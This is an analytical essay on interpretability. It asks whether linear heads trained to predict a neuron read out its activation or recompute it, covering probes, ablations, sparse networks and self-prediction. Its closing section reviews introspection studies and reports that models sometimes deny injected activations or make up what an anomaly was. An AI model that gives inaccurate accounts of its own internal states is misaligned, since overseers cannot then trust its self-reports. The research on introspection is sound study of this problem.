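Shi and colleagues show that when d uncorrelated features with equal variances share m dimensions, linear heads for all of them leave at least (d − m)/d of the variance unexplained on average. If the 3,072 neurons in a GPT-2 small layer met these conditions, linear heads that read only the layer's 768-dimensional output could explain, on average, at most 25% of a neuron's variance. If the neurons' output weights were also evenly spread and equally long, the best heads would have cosines of 1 with them. But if those weights had length 1, heads that copied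 them without shrinking them would do worse than always guessing each neuron's average activation. Real activations are correlated and vary unequally, so some neurons should be much easier to predict than this limit suggests. A head that reads the later residual stream can also use the neuron's inputs.

A nonlinear head may recover what a linear one can't. In the three-neuron example, a ReLU turns the false −0.5 into 0, so the readout is exact whenever only one neuron is active. If all three are equally active, however, their outputs add up to zero, and no head can distinguish this from all three being inactive. Shi and colleagues also analyze a network that stores two independent on-off features in opposite directions along a single dimension. A linear head explains half of each feature's variance, however rarely the features occur. With a ReLU, the head explains about 95% if each feature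 is present 5% of the time, because errors arise only when both are present.

For this reason, Garg and colleagues separate linear representation, in which features add up along directions, from linear accessibility, in which linear probes can read them. In *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026) illustrate the difference with a million features, of which 100 are active at once. They estimate that a nonlinear method needs about 920 dimensions to recover the features and a linear one needs about 20,000, while a typical transformer has 4,096. These estimates are rough because they leave out constant factors. The linear figure also comes from a guarantee for every possible combination of 100 features, and Garg and colleagues show that adding a bias and an activation function to the probe doesn't help much with such a guarantee. A ReLU helps in the small examples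 because the combinations it fails on are rare.

A head that reads the neuron's own input and predicts its pre-activation can still recover the neuron's weights, as long as the input varies in every direction. Superposition may make this recovery more likely, because features that point in many directions leave fewer directions without variance.

### Correlated features

When a head can't read the neuron's activation exactly, it can predict more accurately by using a feature correlated with that activation. Suppose the target neuron writes to the first entry of the stream with a weight of 1, and an unrelated neuron writes to the same entry with a weight of −1. The second entry contains a different feature, whose correlation with the target's activation is 0.9. The two activations and the feature each have a variance of 1, and the unrelated neuron's activation is independent of the other two.

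The first entry alone explains half of the target's variance, and the second alone explains 81%. The best linear head uses both, with weights of about (0.16, 0.76), and explains 84%. The cosine between these weights and the target's output weights, (1, 0), is 0.21. So the head is fairly accurate but depends mainly on a feature that the target neuron neither reads nor writes. If the correlation doesn't hold in new data, R² falls to about −0.3, which is worse than guessing the average.

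Barin-Pacela and colleagues study this kind of failure with known features in superposition. Their training inputs combine the first feature with the second, or the second with the third, and their test inputs combine the first with the third. They show that a linear probe can be perfect on the training combinations and still fail on the new one. A boundary that is straight in terms of the features may bend once the network compresses them into fewer dimensions, and the training combinations may cover only a part of it that looks straight. The weights of such a probe depend on which combinations the researcher included. In that case, a low cosine with the neuron may be a useful warning, but the duplicated inputs produce the same low cosine even though the probe has no such weakness.

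### Sparsity penalties and subspaces

One way to make the comparison more informative is to replace the ridge penalty with a penalty on the sum of the absolute weights, which favours heads that use few inputs. With the 25 noisy near-copies and enough data, a small penalty of this kind puts all the weight on the entry that the neuron reads, and the cosine rises from 0.58 to 1. It doesn't help with exact copies, because the sum of the absolute weights is 1 whether the head uses one copy or all 25, so the penalty doesn't favour the right one. A strict limit on the number of inputs would make the head use only one copy, but which one it used would be arbitrary.

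A sparsity penalty also assumes that the correct weights are sparse in the coordinates the researcher uses. This is reasonable for a head on a layer's activations, where a pure readout has a single nonzero weight, but less reasonable in the residual stream. Arora and colleagues note that MLP activations have privileged coordinates, because the nonlinearity acts on each neuron separately, but MLP outputs do not have them. A neuron that reads the stream may have hundreds of moderate weights, and a penalty that removes most of them makes even a probe that began as a perfect copy differ from the neuron.

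Another option is to compare subspaces instead of single vectors. In the example with exact copies, 25 heads with different random starting weights would divide their weight among the copies in different ways, and together they would span all 25 entries. That subspace contains the neuron's weights. A random vector in 768 dimensions would have about 3% of its squared length there, so the complete overlap is strong evidence that the heads and the neuron use the same group of inputs.

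The drawback is that a subspace contains weights for many different functions. This one also contains the weights of a neuron that reads the tenth copy, and of one that subtracts the second copy from the first and always gets zero. Larger subspaces are even less informative, since one with 384 dimensions contains half of a random vector's squared length on average. But some features can't be reduced to a single direction. Shi and colleagues describe evidence that language models represent the days of the week as a circle in a two-dimensional plane, and that changing the activations in this plane changes the models' answers on two tasks. Researchers still dispute whether the circle is a single feature or several correlated ones. For a neuron that responds to Tuesday, a researcher would need to report how much of its weight vector lies in the plane and which direction that part points.

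If the feature directions are known, the researcher can distinguish the two cases that had the same cosine of 0.2 by comparing how the head and the neuron respond to each direction. For the duplicated signal, both respond with 1 to an input in which all 25 copies are 1. The polysemantic neuron responds to all 25 features, while the head responds to only one. In a real network, though, the directions have to come from a method such as a sparse autoencoder. In Barin-Pacela and colleagues' controlled experiments, sparse autoencoders learned directions that were substantially wrong, and a better way of working out which features were active didn't make up for this.

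### Networks with sparse weights

Researchers can also change the network. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, published by OpenAI in November 2025, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues trained transformers on Python code and, after every training step, set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. A neuron in such a model can take input from only a few entries of the residual stream, which makes the model less likely to spread a concept over many entries.

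The researchers then looked for the smallest circuit that could do each of 20 simple tasks. They froze as many components as possible at their average activations and counted the connections that remained. The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models with the same overall loss. One circuit, for example, chooses whether to end a string with a single or double quotation mark. One of its neurons detects an opening quotation mark of either kind, and another is positive for double quotes and negative for single ones. An attention head then carries the type of quotation mark to the end of the string. The two neurons and the two attention channels they feed have 41 connections to the rest of the network, and the circuit uses 9 of them.

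Gao and colleagues' models would suit the comparison well, although they didn't train prediction heads for these neurons. When a neuron has only a few nonzero input weights, a researcher can check whether a head uses the same entries with the same signs. A sparsity penalty on the head also makes sense here, because the neuron's weights are sparse.

However, these models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of similar ability, and Gao and colleagues had difficulty keeping them interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. They also still contain polysemantic neurons. In the more complex tasks, concepts were spread over several components that also did other things, although much less than in ordinary models.

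A comparison in a sparse model is also not direct evidence about a neuron in an ordinary one. Gao and colleagues tried to connect the two with "bridges", small trained maps that translate activations between an ordinary model and a sparse model trained alongside it. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated the change, the ordinary model became much more likely to produce a single quote. The effect was weaker in a second test, on whether a line of code should end in a colon. A head's weights could pass through such a bridge too, but any mismatch might then come from the bridge.

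Inputs can be correlated even when the weights are sparse. If two entries of the residual stream are equal on every training text and the neuron uses only the first, a sparse head may use only the second. The head would then predict the neuron perfectly on those texts, but its weights would have a cosine of exactly 0 with the neuron's input weights.

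## What published comparisons of probe and neuron weights have found

No published study appears to have trained a linear head on a single neuron and compared the head's weights with the neuron's input weights. Premakumar and colleagues come closest, because the heads in their networks predict actual neurons. Other researchers have compared neurons' weights with those of probes for concepts, such as the colour of a piece on a board or the year a song came out.

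### Networks that predict their own activations

Premakumar and colleagues' simplest experiment used MNIST, a standard set of images of handwritten digits. The network had one hidden layer of 64, 128, 256 or 512 neurons. From this layer's activations, a, a final linear layer computed both the scores for the ten digits and a prediction, â, of the activations themselves. Training minimised a joint loss:

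L = w_c·L_c + (w_s/n)·‖â − a‖²

Here L_c is the classification loss, n is the number of activations to predict, and w_c and w_s set the importance of the two tasks. The researchers tried five values of w_s between 1 and 50, plus a baseline without self-prediction. They trained each version ten times for 50 epochs (passes through the training images).

Self-prediction generally made the networks simpler by both of the paper's measures. The final layer's weights were closer to zero, and the real log canonical threshold, an estimate of how many parameters a network effectively uses, was lower. Accuracy on the digits barely changed, except that networks with 64 or 128 hidden neurons did badly when w_s was 20 or 50.

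These results don't show how the head makes its predictions. The evidence on that comes from the LessWrong post *Self-prediction acts as an emergent regularizer*, which reports that the prediction weights W moved towards the identity matrix I, as readout requires, but that W − I did not approach zero.

The authors attributed the gap to local optima and told a commenter that self-prediction "isn't just a separate output block". But their paper describes the predictions as extra outputs of the final layer, which supports the commenter's point that a perfect identity shouldn't make classification worse.

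### Whether local optima explain the gap

The authors' own gradient provides a way to check their explanation. With the biases set to zero, the gradient of the squared prediction error with respect to W is

2(W − I)AAᵀ

where each column of A holds the layer's activations for one input. For fixed activations, it confirms that there are no inferior local optima. Training can settle only where (W − I)AAᵀ is zero. Multiplying this on the right by (W − I)ᵀ and adding up the diagonal entries gives ‖(W − I)A‖², which is the total squared error. So wherever training settles, every prediction is exact.

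W can still differ from I in directions in which the activations never vary, and training may also stop before W has converged. If the activations have variance s in some direction, each step of gradient descent with learning rate η multiplies the difference between W and I in that direction by 1 − 2ηs. After 50,000 steps with a learning rate of 0.01, 90% of the original difference remains if the variance is 0.0001, but almost none remains if it is 0.01.

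Premakumar and colleagues' training settings allow a more realistic estimate. They used batches of 64 images, a learning rate of 0.005 and a momentum of 0.9, which makes slow progress about ten times faster. MNIST has 60,000 training images, so 50 epochs are about 46,900 steps. The joint loss also divides the prediction error by n, which slows learning in wide layers. If the activations had been fixed throughout, the following share of the original difference would remain:

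| Variance in the direction | 512 neurons, w_s = 1 | 64 neurons, w_s = 1 | 512 neurons, w_s = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.1 | 40% | 0.07% | 0% |
| 0.01 | 91% | 48% | 1% |
| 0.001 | 99% | 93% | 63% |

A layer of 512 neurons that all respond to the same digit images probably has many directions with variance well below 0.1. If so, slow learning alone could explain much of the gap, at least when w_s is small.

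The gap can be large even if the head predicts well. Suppose the activations of 512 neurons have a variance of 1 in 112 directions and 0.001 in the other 400, and the head's weights start at zero. With w_s = 1, the head would explain more than 99% of the variance in the activations, but the length of W − I (the square root of the sum of its squared entries) would fall only from 22.6 to 19.8. If the 112 directions were spread evenly over the neurons, each row of W would have a cosine of only about 0.48 with the vector that selects its neuron. A researcher could easily mistake this for a half-learned readout, although the remaining error is tiny.

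The size of W − I is therefore a poor measure of how well the head predicts. Multiplying W − I by the activations gives the actual errors (apart from the biases), but Premakumar and colleagues don't report these for self-prediction. Perfect self-prediction is possible here because the head receives the values it has to predict. Another commenter on the post noticed that the errors weren't reported and assumed that the self-predictions must have been far from perfect, because perfect self-modeling is possible only in trivial cases, but this is a trivial case. Freezing the network and training the head for longer would show whether the gap closes.

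### When the activations change too

The activations changed during training in the actual experiments, but the authors' explanation, a local optimum with some prediction error left over, still can't be right. The classification loss doesn't depend on the prediction rows of W, so if joint training has settled, the gradient for those rows must still be zero and the predictions on the training data must still be exact. The same argument works with biases included. It would fail if the network had a penalty on its weights, but the authors wrote in the comments that they had added no batch normalisation or other regularisation.

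What changes is that the network gains a second way to make the error zero. Consider a single activation a and a single prediction weight w, with no bias and no classification task. The loss is (w − 1)²a², which is zero if w = 1 or if a = 0. When training adjusts both numbers in very small steps, (w − 1)² − a² stays constant. The result then depends on the starting point:

| Start | End |
|---|---|
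| w = 0, a = 2 | w = 1, a = 1.73 |
| w = 0, a = 0.5 | w = 0.13, a = 0 |

In the first case, the head learns to read out the neuron. In the second, training silences the neuron before the head has learned much, so w stays far from 1 even though the prediction is perfect. The classification task should keep training from silencing activations that the network needs to recognise digits, so W would approach the identity in the directions that matter for the digits and stop short of it in others. The paper's answer is right in a looser sense, because the interaction between the two tasks helps determine which of many perfect solutions training approaches.

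This also affects how to interpret the paper's main result. When W and the biases are zero, the prediction error is ‖a‖², so self-prediction begins as an ordinary penalty on large activations. One commenter asked whether such a penalty would simplify the networks just as much without self-prediction, and the authors said they would add the comparison to their plans.

A penalty of this kind might also explain why the small networks failed. Each neuron's share of the loss is w_s/n, so with w_s = 50 it is 0.78 for 64 neurons but only 0.10 for 512. This doesn't fit every result, because the paper reports a failure for 128 neurons with w_s = 20 (a share of 0.16) but not for 256 neurons with w_s = 50, where the share is higher (0.20).

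### Probes for Othello boards

When a probe predicts a concept, a similarity between its weights and a neuron's suggests that the neuron reads or writes the concept's direction. The similarity can't show that the probe recomputes the neuron, because the probe wasn't trained to predict that neuron. These studies still show what cosines occur in trained networks and how far researchers can trust them.

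Several published comparisons use Othello-GPT, a small transformer trained only to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. Earlier linear probes, trained to tell whether each square was black, white or empty, had an error rate of 20.4%. *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation* (Nanda, 2023) found that linear probes work well if they instead distinguish the current player's pieces ("mine") from the opponent's ("theirs"). *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) is a formal paper reporting the same finding.

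In the earlier write-up, Nanda also compared the probe with individual neurons. The probe had three rows of weights for each square, and he combined them into two directions, one for "mine" against "theirs" and one for "blank" against the average of the other two. Using differences between rows avoids the offset problem of softmax heads. He calculated the cosines between these directions and the input weights of one neuron in layer 5. The neuron seemed to detect a blank square at C0, an opponent's piece at D1 and one of the player's own pieces at E2. These squares lie on a diagonal, so when this pattern occurs, the player can legally move to C0 and capture the piece at D1.

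The probe's directions together explained 64% of the neuron's input weights. These directions span at most 124 of the model's 512 dimensions, so a random vector would have about 24% of its squared length in that span. If Nanda's figure is also a share of squared length, the match is far above chance, but over a third of the neuron's weight vector lies outside the probe's directions. The neuron's weights must match any single square's direction less closely than they match all the directions together. Each cosine would be 0.46 if the neuron used only the three squares and weighted them equally, and if their directions were at right angles.

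Errors in the probe also limit its cosine with the neuron's input weights. Nanda points out that a probe might work perfectly well even if its cosine with the "true" direction is 0.7. A neuron whose input weights matched the true direction exactly would then have a cosine of 0.7 with the probe.

Nanda next checked this interpretation of the weights against the neuron's activations. Nearly all of the neuron's high activations came from boards with the three-square pattern, but its activations were also negative on many boards with the pattern. So the pattern seems necessary for a high activation but not sufficient. The neuron's output also slightly raised the score for a move at D1, which makes no sense if D1 is occupied.

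Nanda looked at the output weights of the layer 3 neurons whose activations varied most. Some had striking patterns of similarity with the "mine" versus "theirs" directions, with cosines of about 0.3. He warned that neurons with cosines of this size might also be doing other things.

A stronger match turned out to be misleading. The output weights of several layer 4 neurons each seemed to line up with the "blank" direction of a single square, suggesting that each neuron computed whether that square was blank. Nanda became suspicious because the model shouldn't need neurons for this. A square is blank if nobody has played there, which attention can detect from earlier moves.

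The neurons' output weights were even more similar to the model's unembedding (the weights that turn the final residual stream into a score for each move), with cosines of about 0.8 to 0.9. A move is legal only on a blank square, so a high score for a square implies that the square is blank. Nanda had trained the probe late in the network, after layer 6, and it had probably learned to use these scores as evidence. The neurons may therefore have been raising the scores of moves instead of detecting blank squares. Comparing the output weights with random vectors wouldn't have revealed the mistake, because they really did match the probe, so it took a comparison with a second plausible direction that matched better.

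In his causal tests, Nanda reversed the residual stream's component along the "mine" against "theirs" direction for one square, partway through the network, without editing any neurons directly. The model then mostly predicted moves that were legal on the changed board. The tests covered only a few games, and some needed a different layer or a larger change. They are evidence that the model uses the direction, but they don't show which neurons read it.

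Du, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *How GPT Learns Layer by Layer*, compared probe and neuron weights in every layer of a similar model with a 512-dimensional residual stream. They trained separate probes on each layer and calculated the cosine similarity between those probes and the weights of the layer's neurons. They say the results were similar for the MLP input and output weights, and they mainly present those for the input weights. For each square, they counted the neurons whose weights had a cosine similarity above 0.2 with the "my color" probe.

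In 512 dimensions, the cosine between two random vectors has a standard deviation of 0.044, so the 0.2 threshold is about 4.5 standard deviations above zero. If each layer has 2,048 neurons, as in Nanda's model, random vectors would produce about one match every three layers, counting all 64 squares. Chance matches are much more common if the trained weights are concentrated in fewer dimensions. With 100 effective dimensions, about 46 neurons per layer would pass the threshold for each square by chance. Du and colleagues don't publish the individual cosines or counts for a baseline such as probes trained on shuffled labels, so it isn't clear which estimate is closer.

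The paper treats the cosine as a measure of how much a neuron contributes to classifying a square. A neuron's contribution also depends on the length of its output weights and on how strongly and how often it is active, so a neuron with a cosine of 0.5 contributes nothing if it never fires. The probes also end in a softmax, and the paper doesn't mention removing the shared offset from their weights. That offset could raise or lower the counts for many squares at once.

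Du and colleagues found that the matching neurons were scattered over the board, while features from sparse autoencoders formed clearer patterns at the edges, corners and centre. They attribute this to a weakness of linear probes. However, they selected the autoencoder features by how well the features classified squares and the neurons by the direction of their weights, so the two maps measure different things. They also didn't remove or change any of the matching neurons to see whether the model's moves depended on them.

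### Neurons for places and dates

In *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, Gurnee and Tegmark (2023) searched for matching neurons in the much larger Llama-2 models. They gave the models news headlines and the names of places, historical figures, and works of art and entertainment, then trained ridge regression probes on the residual stream to predict locations and dates. In the 70-billion-parameter model, a probe 60% of the way through the network had an R² of 0.91 for places around the world and 0.89 for the release dates of songs, films and books.

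To see whether the model used these directions, Gurnee and Tegmark looked for neurons whose input or output weights had a high cosine similarity with a probe. They then used each neuron's weights as a probe, taking the dot product of the weights with the recorded activations and comparing the results with the true places and dates. The main text reports these comparisons but not the cosine similarities.

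Their most detailed example is neuron 3610 in layer 19 of the 7-billion-parameter model, which has a correlation of 0.77 with release dates. If this is an ordinary correlation, the neuron explains 59% of the variance, compared with 79% for a linear probe at about the same depth. These two figures also give a rough estimate of the Mahalanobis cosine between the neuron and the probe. The errors of a least-squares probe are uncorrelated with every linear function of its input. If the neuron's weighted sum is such a function, its correlation with the probe's predictions is

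0.77 / √0.79 ≈ 0.87

The estimate ignores the ridge penalty and assumes that both figures come from the same data. It also gives no information about the plain cosine, which could be much lower. Llama-2's neurons are gated, so even a close match with one input vector wouldn't fully determine the neuron's activation.

A match with a probe for latitude is also hard to interpret. Gurnee and Tegmark note that a model might only represent which country a place is in. A probe could then predict latitude by adding up the country directions, each weighted by the country's latitude. Its direction would result from the probe's training rather than match a quantity the model represents. When they left whole countries out of the probe's training data, the average error for probes on the 70-billion-parameter model rose from 0.07 to 0.16, on a scale where guessing gives 0.5. They consider this weak evidence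 that the model represents location itself.

The matching neurons add to that evidence because they formed during training on text, without coordinates as labels, and respond to location across different kinds of places. Gurnee and Tegmark treat a neuron's accuracy as a lower bound on how well the model represents a feature, and the probe's accuracy as an approximate upper bound. They expect most features to be in superposition, which would make single neurons the wrong level of analysis. Failing to find a matching neuron would therefore be weak evidence that the model doesn't use a probe's direction.

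They also tested the time neuron causally by giving the model prompts that named a song, film or book and ended in "was written in 19", and fixing the neuron's activation at a range of values. Changing the activation could alter the predicted decade for all three works. They ran the same test on nine other neurons in the layer for comparison. The test shows that the time neuron's output can affect predictions about dates, which is more than the Othello comparisons established for any neuron. But fixing the activation overrides the neuron's input, so the test can't show that the neuron normally gets its value from the probe's direction.

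More recently, *The Other Mind* (2025) selected time neurons differently, using statistical filtering to find neurons that respond preferentially to particular years in ten open models. These typically made up 0.67% to 1.71% of the neurons in the MLP layers. In layer 71 of Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, a logarithmic formula fitted the neurons' responses to past years with an R² of 0.756. Such a formula describes when neurons respond, but many different input weights could produce the same responses.

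### Models that report their own activations

The commenter who asked about the circuitry for self-prediction also suggested fine-tuning language models on the same task. eggsyntax started a project with this aim, neuron-self-report, in April 2025 and last updated it in mid-May. Its one-line description doesn't include any findings.

Comparing weights would be harder in such a project than with a linear head. The model gives its answer at a later token than the one where the neuron was active, so attention has to carry the information forward, and several layers may transform it. The output weights for number words are applied to the result, so they needn't resemble the neuron's input or output weights. Fine-tuning may also change the neuron itself, as in Premakumar and colleagues' networks, unless the researcher freezes the layers up to and including the neuron's.

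Related studies therefore look at what models can report. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) fine-tuned models on tens of thousands of example explanations of a model's internal computations. A model trained to explain its own computations generally did better than a different model trained to explain them, even if the other model was much more capable. The paper attributes this partly to privileged access to the model's own internals. Such access could mean readout, but the better score doesn't establish that, because a model that recomputes the answer also has the advantage of already containing the features and weights that produced the original result.

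Hahami, Sinha and Jain (2026), in *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)*, study whether small language models can detect and report changes to their own activations. They add a concept vector to the residual stream and test whether the model reports the change accurately. This design is better at ruling out recomputation, because the model can't infer the added vector from the prompt. If the model does better than it would by guessing, its correct reports must depend on the vector or its later effects. However, the design doesn't directly answer the question about single neurons, because a concept vector can change the activations of many neurons at once.

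## Testing a match by changing the neuron

A prediction head can have a cosine of 1 with a neuron's input weights w and still depend on the neuron's output. Suppose a ReLU neuron is always active, has no bias, and writes along output weights u with w·u = 1. The dot product of w with the stream after the neuron is then twice the activation. A head with weights 0.5w therefore predicts the activation perfectly, but deleting the neuron halves the prediction.

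When a linear head with weights v reads the stream directly after the neuron, a researcher can calculate how much the head's prediction depends on the neuron. The prediction changes by v·u when the activation rises by 1, where u is the neuron's output weights. Comparing v with the input weights w doesn't reveal this. With even one more layer in between, attention and other neurons also respond to what the neuron wrote, and how strongly they respond depends on the text. The researcher then has to change the neuron's activation, run the network and see what the head predicts.

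### Three interventions

Ablation removes a neuron's normal contribution by replacing its activation with zero, its average, or its value on another text (resampling). In activation setting, the researcher chooses the value. A third test changes the neuron's inputs but holds its activation at the original value.

In the three-number example, the input is (0.2, 0.4, 0.6), the activation is 0.666, and the readout head has the weights (0, 0.5, 0) and a constant of −0.2. This head recovers the activation because the input's second entry is always 0.4 before the neuron writes. With that entry fixed, a second head, with the weights (0.34, 0.505, 1.01) and a constant of −0.21, recomputes the neuron on every input that activates it. The second head's weights are at right angles to the neuron's output weights and have a cosine of 0.90 with its input weights. Averaging the two heads gives one that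 is half readout and half recomputation.

| Intervention | Recomputation | Readout | Even mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.666 | 0.666 | 0.666 |
| Ablate the neuron (activation 0) | 0.666 | 0 | 0.333 |
| Set the activation to 2 | 0.666 | 2 | 1.333 |
| Raise the third input to 0.8, hold the activation at 0.666 | 0.868 | 0.666 | 0.767 |

Setting the neuron to several values gives the slope of the prediction against the neuron's value, which here is 0 for recomputation, 1 for readout and 0.5 for the mixture. The earlier head with weights −20w has a slope of 21, and ablating the neuron changes the head's prediction to about −13, so it isn't an ordinary blend of recomputation and readout.

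Changing the inputs is necessary because a head that relies on a correlated feature can pass the other two tests as easily as one that recomputes the neuron's value. If the head recomputes the value, its prediction should move to what the neuron would have had on the new inputs, which is 0.868 here.

Raising the second entry by 0.1 would barely affect the neuron, but it would raise both heads' predictions by about 0.05, because both treat that entry as a constant. It is safer to take the whole stream from a second real text and add the neuron's contribution from the first. A recomputing head then predicts the neuron's activation on the second text, and a readout head predicts its activation on the first. With many pairs of texts, the researcher can regress the predictions on the neuron's normal activations for the two texts, and the two coefficients estimate the shares of readout and recomputation.

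For a head on the later stream, the causal and weight results combine as follows.

| When the activation changes, the prediction | Weights close to the input weights | Weights not close to the input weights |
|---|---|---|
| Stays the same | Recomputation, if the prediction also follows the neuron's inputs | Recomputation with weights that training has distorted, or reliance on a correlated feature |
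| Changes by the same amount | Readout of a neuron that writes where it reads | Ordinary readout |
| Changes by part of that amount | Mixture, as with the head 0.5w | Mixture, or readout spread over several neurons with the same signal |

A head at the neuron's own input always falls in the top row, because the neuron's output can't reach it. Ablating the neuron leaves the head's prediction unchanged whether or not the head recomputes the activation, so only changes to the inputs are informative. The head is still useful as a control, since any change in its prediction after ablation would point to an error in the code.

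### Values outside the normal range

Zero may be a value that the neuron never takes. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, put all the common kinds of ablation on one scale. They pair each text with a partner that differs in one respect, such as a true statement and its false version. If m is the midpoint of the neuron's two activations and Δ is the partner's activation minus the original's, then setting the activation to a value r corresponds to a dose of

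λ = 2(m − r)/Δ

The original activation has a dose of 1, the midpoint 0 and the partner's activation −1. Suppose a neuron's activation is 5 on the true statement and 3 on the false one. Setting it to zero on the true statement gives a dose of 2(4 − 0)/(−2) = −4. This reverses the neuron's signal and makes it four times as strong, although the researcher may think it removes the signal. In Ahmad and colleagues' experiments, the response of later components levelled off at doses beyond −1, so a slope calculated from such an ablation could be too small.

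Zero is an ordinary value for a ReLU neuron that is inactive on most text. But setting the neuron to zero changes nothing on tokens where it is already inactive, so averaging over all tokens would make almost any head look independent of the neuron. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) handled a similar problem for attention heads by measuring each one on the 2% of tokens where its direct effect was largest.

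Removing a neuron can also change the scale s by which normalisation divides the stream. This slightly shifts the prediction of a head that reads the normalised stream, even if the head only recomputes the neuron's activation. Holding s at its original value prevents this shift.

### Later layers that compensate

Other components may compensate for an ablation. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) ablated one attention layer of a language model and found that another layer compensated. This happened even in models trained without dropout, which randomly switches off units during training and so might be expected to encourage backups. *Explorations of Self-Repair* found compensation for single attention heads too, but it was imperfect and noisy.

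If a later component replaces the signal removed by ablation, a readout head's prediction survives and the head appears to recompute. A recomputing head can also look like a readout head if it doesn't read the neuron's output directly but reads something a later component writes in response to that output, because ablating the neuron then changes the head's prediction.

How serious this is depends on the kind of compensation. *Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) studied an attention head in GPT-2 Small that lowers the score of a word when earlier layers are about to repeat it. If a researcher ablates the components that were promoting the word, the head suppresses it less, so part of the lost score comes back. When the model had to complete a sentence with the right name, two suppressing heads accounted for 39% of the compensation. Other heads were true backups, which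 contributed little until the ablation and then took over the missing function.

Ahmad and colleagues argue that most compensation is suppressive. In four language models, they found one or two neurons that carried more than half of the model's preference for the correct verdict, "true" or "false", on a factual statement. They varied these neurons' activations in steps and measured the contributions of 81 later components, including neurons and other directions in the weights. The contributions of 68 components changed reliably with the neurons' signal, and 52 of those opposed it. Straight lines fitted to the contributions at three activation levels predicted those at intermediate levels with an R² of 0.65 to 0.91, depending on the model.

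A later component that cancels a fixed share of what the neuron writes shouldn't hide a readout. If it always cancels 40%, a head trained on the later stream learns to scale up the remaining 60%. Ablating the neuron removes both the signal and the cancellation, so the prediction still falls to zero. A backup that switches on only when the neuron is missing is more of a problem, but it should appear as a bend when the researcher plots the prediction against several activation values. The researcher can also freeze the later components at their original values, which leaves only the direct path from the neuron to the head.

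### Comparing weights with interventions directly

*What needs to go right for an induction head?* (Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues, 2024) measured the same connections both from the weights and by ablation. An induction head is an attention head that finds an earlier occurrence of the current item and copies what followed it. It relies on heads in an earlier layer that record which item came before. Singh and colleagues trained small transformers with two attention layers, eight heads per layer and no MLPs. The models had to label a handwritten character by finding the same character earlier in the sequence.

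To measure connections from the weights, they used the composition score:

score = ‖W_in W_out‖ / (‖W_in‖ ‖W_out‖)

W_out is the matrix the earlier attention head uses to write to the stream, W_in is one of the matrices the later head uses to read from it, and ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. If each matrix is replaced by a single neuron's weights, the score is the absolute cosine between the first neuron's output weights and the second's input weights. Two random matrices in the model's 64 dimensions would score about 0.125.

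For the causal measurement, Singh and colleagues left only one attention head active in each layer and tested the network's accuracy. The strongest pair reached 90%. Three first-layer heads each supported at least one second-layer head, and two of them supported more than one. The composition scores also picked out the most important connections, but Singh and colleagues describe them as "way noisier" and much harder to interpret. One likely reason is that the score, like plain cosine, counts directions that the activations hardly use.

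Their simplest ablations were misleading too. Removing any single attention head from the second layer lowered accuracy by at most about one percentage point. The strongest head alone reached 98%, and so did the other heads together without it. The same redundancy could affect a prediction head. If it reads 25 neurons that carry the same signal and weights them equally, ablating the target neuron lowers the head's prediction by only 4%, which looks like recomputation. Ablating all 25 would show that the head reads the signal from them.

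In a newer comparison, Ahmad and colleagues calculated the cosine between the write direction of the neuron they changed and the input weights of each later component, relative to 2,000 random readers in the same layer. Its rank correlation with the strength of the measured response was between 0.55 and 0.82 in the four models. The weights therefore gave a useful ranking, but in the weakest case they explained only about 30% of the variation in ranks. They also didn't predict the sign of the response, which shows whether a component would support or oppose the neuron's signal.

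Weights did better for the attention head that McDougall and colleagues studied. From its weights alone, they calculated that for 84.7% of GPT-2 Small's vocabulary, attending to a word would make that word one of the ten most suppressed. In real text, this was true in 78.2% of cases where the attention was strong. They then removed everything the head did except the mechanism they had inferred, and 76.9% of its effect on the model's predictions remained. A researcher could test a suspected copy in the same way, by deleting the part of the prediction head's weights that doesn't lie along w and measuring how much accuracy remains.

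### Models that report their own activations

The question of recomputation or readout also applies to language models that answer in words. Lindsey's concept injection, developed at Anthropic, corresponds to setting an activation. He recorded a model's activations for the prompt "Tell me about" followed by a word and subtracted the average over other words. He then added the resulting vector to the residual stream while asking the model whether it noticed an injected thought. At the best layer and strength, Claude Opus 4.1 detected and named the concept in about 20% of trials. The production models made no false reports in 100 trials without an injection. As in Hahami and colleagues' study, the model can't get a correct answer by recomputation.

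A second experiment by Lindsey separates the two explanations more directly. He inserted an unrelated word, such as "bread", into the model's reply and asked whether the model had meant to say it. The model usually answered that the word was an accident. It could have reached this answer by using the text to work out again what it would have said, or by using the activations in which it had prepared its reply. When Lindsey added the "bread" vector to the activations before the inserted word, the model often answered that the word was intentional. The text was the same, so the answer depended at least partly on the earlier activations. Adding the vector after the inserted word had no similar effect.

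Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*, traced such reports to particular components. They injected a vector at one of ten positions and asked the model which position it was. Three open models were right in 44% to 66% of trials, compared with 10% for guessing, although the researchers had selected the concepts that were easiest to locate. When they combined activations from two runs with injections at different positions, the reported position usually matched the run that supplied the activations of one or two attention heads in a later layer. Another group of heads in earlier layers influenced whether the model reported a position at all.

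A model can fail to report a signal that is present in its activations. In a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Introspection*, found clear traces of an injection in the residual stream even though the model denied it by default. After the model had read a document arguing that AI introspection is possible, its detection rate rose from 0.3% to 39.9%, while false positives rose by only 0.6%. Even a correct detection may not involve reading the value, since *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) cites evidence from Lederman and Mahowald that models can notice an anomaly but make up what it was. When testing a single neuron, researchers should therefore set its activation to several values and ask the model how large it is each time, not just whether something changed.

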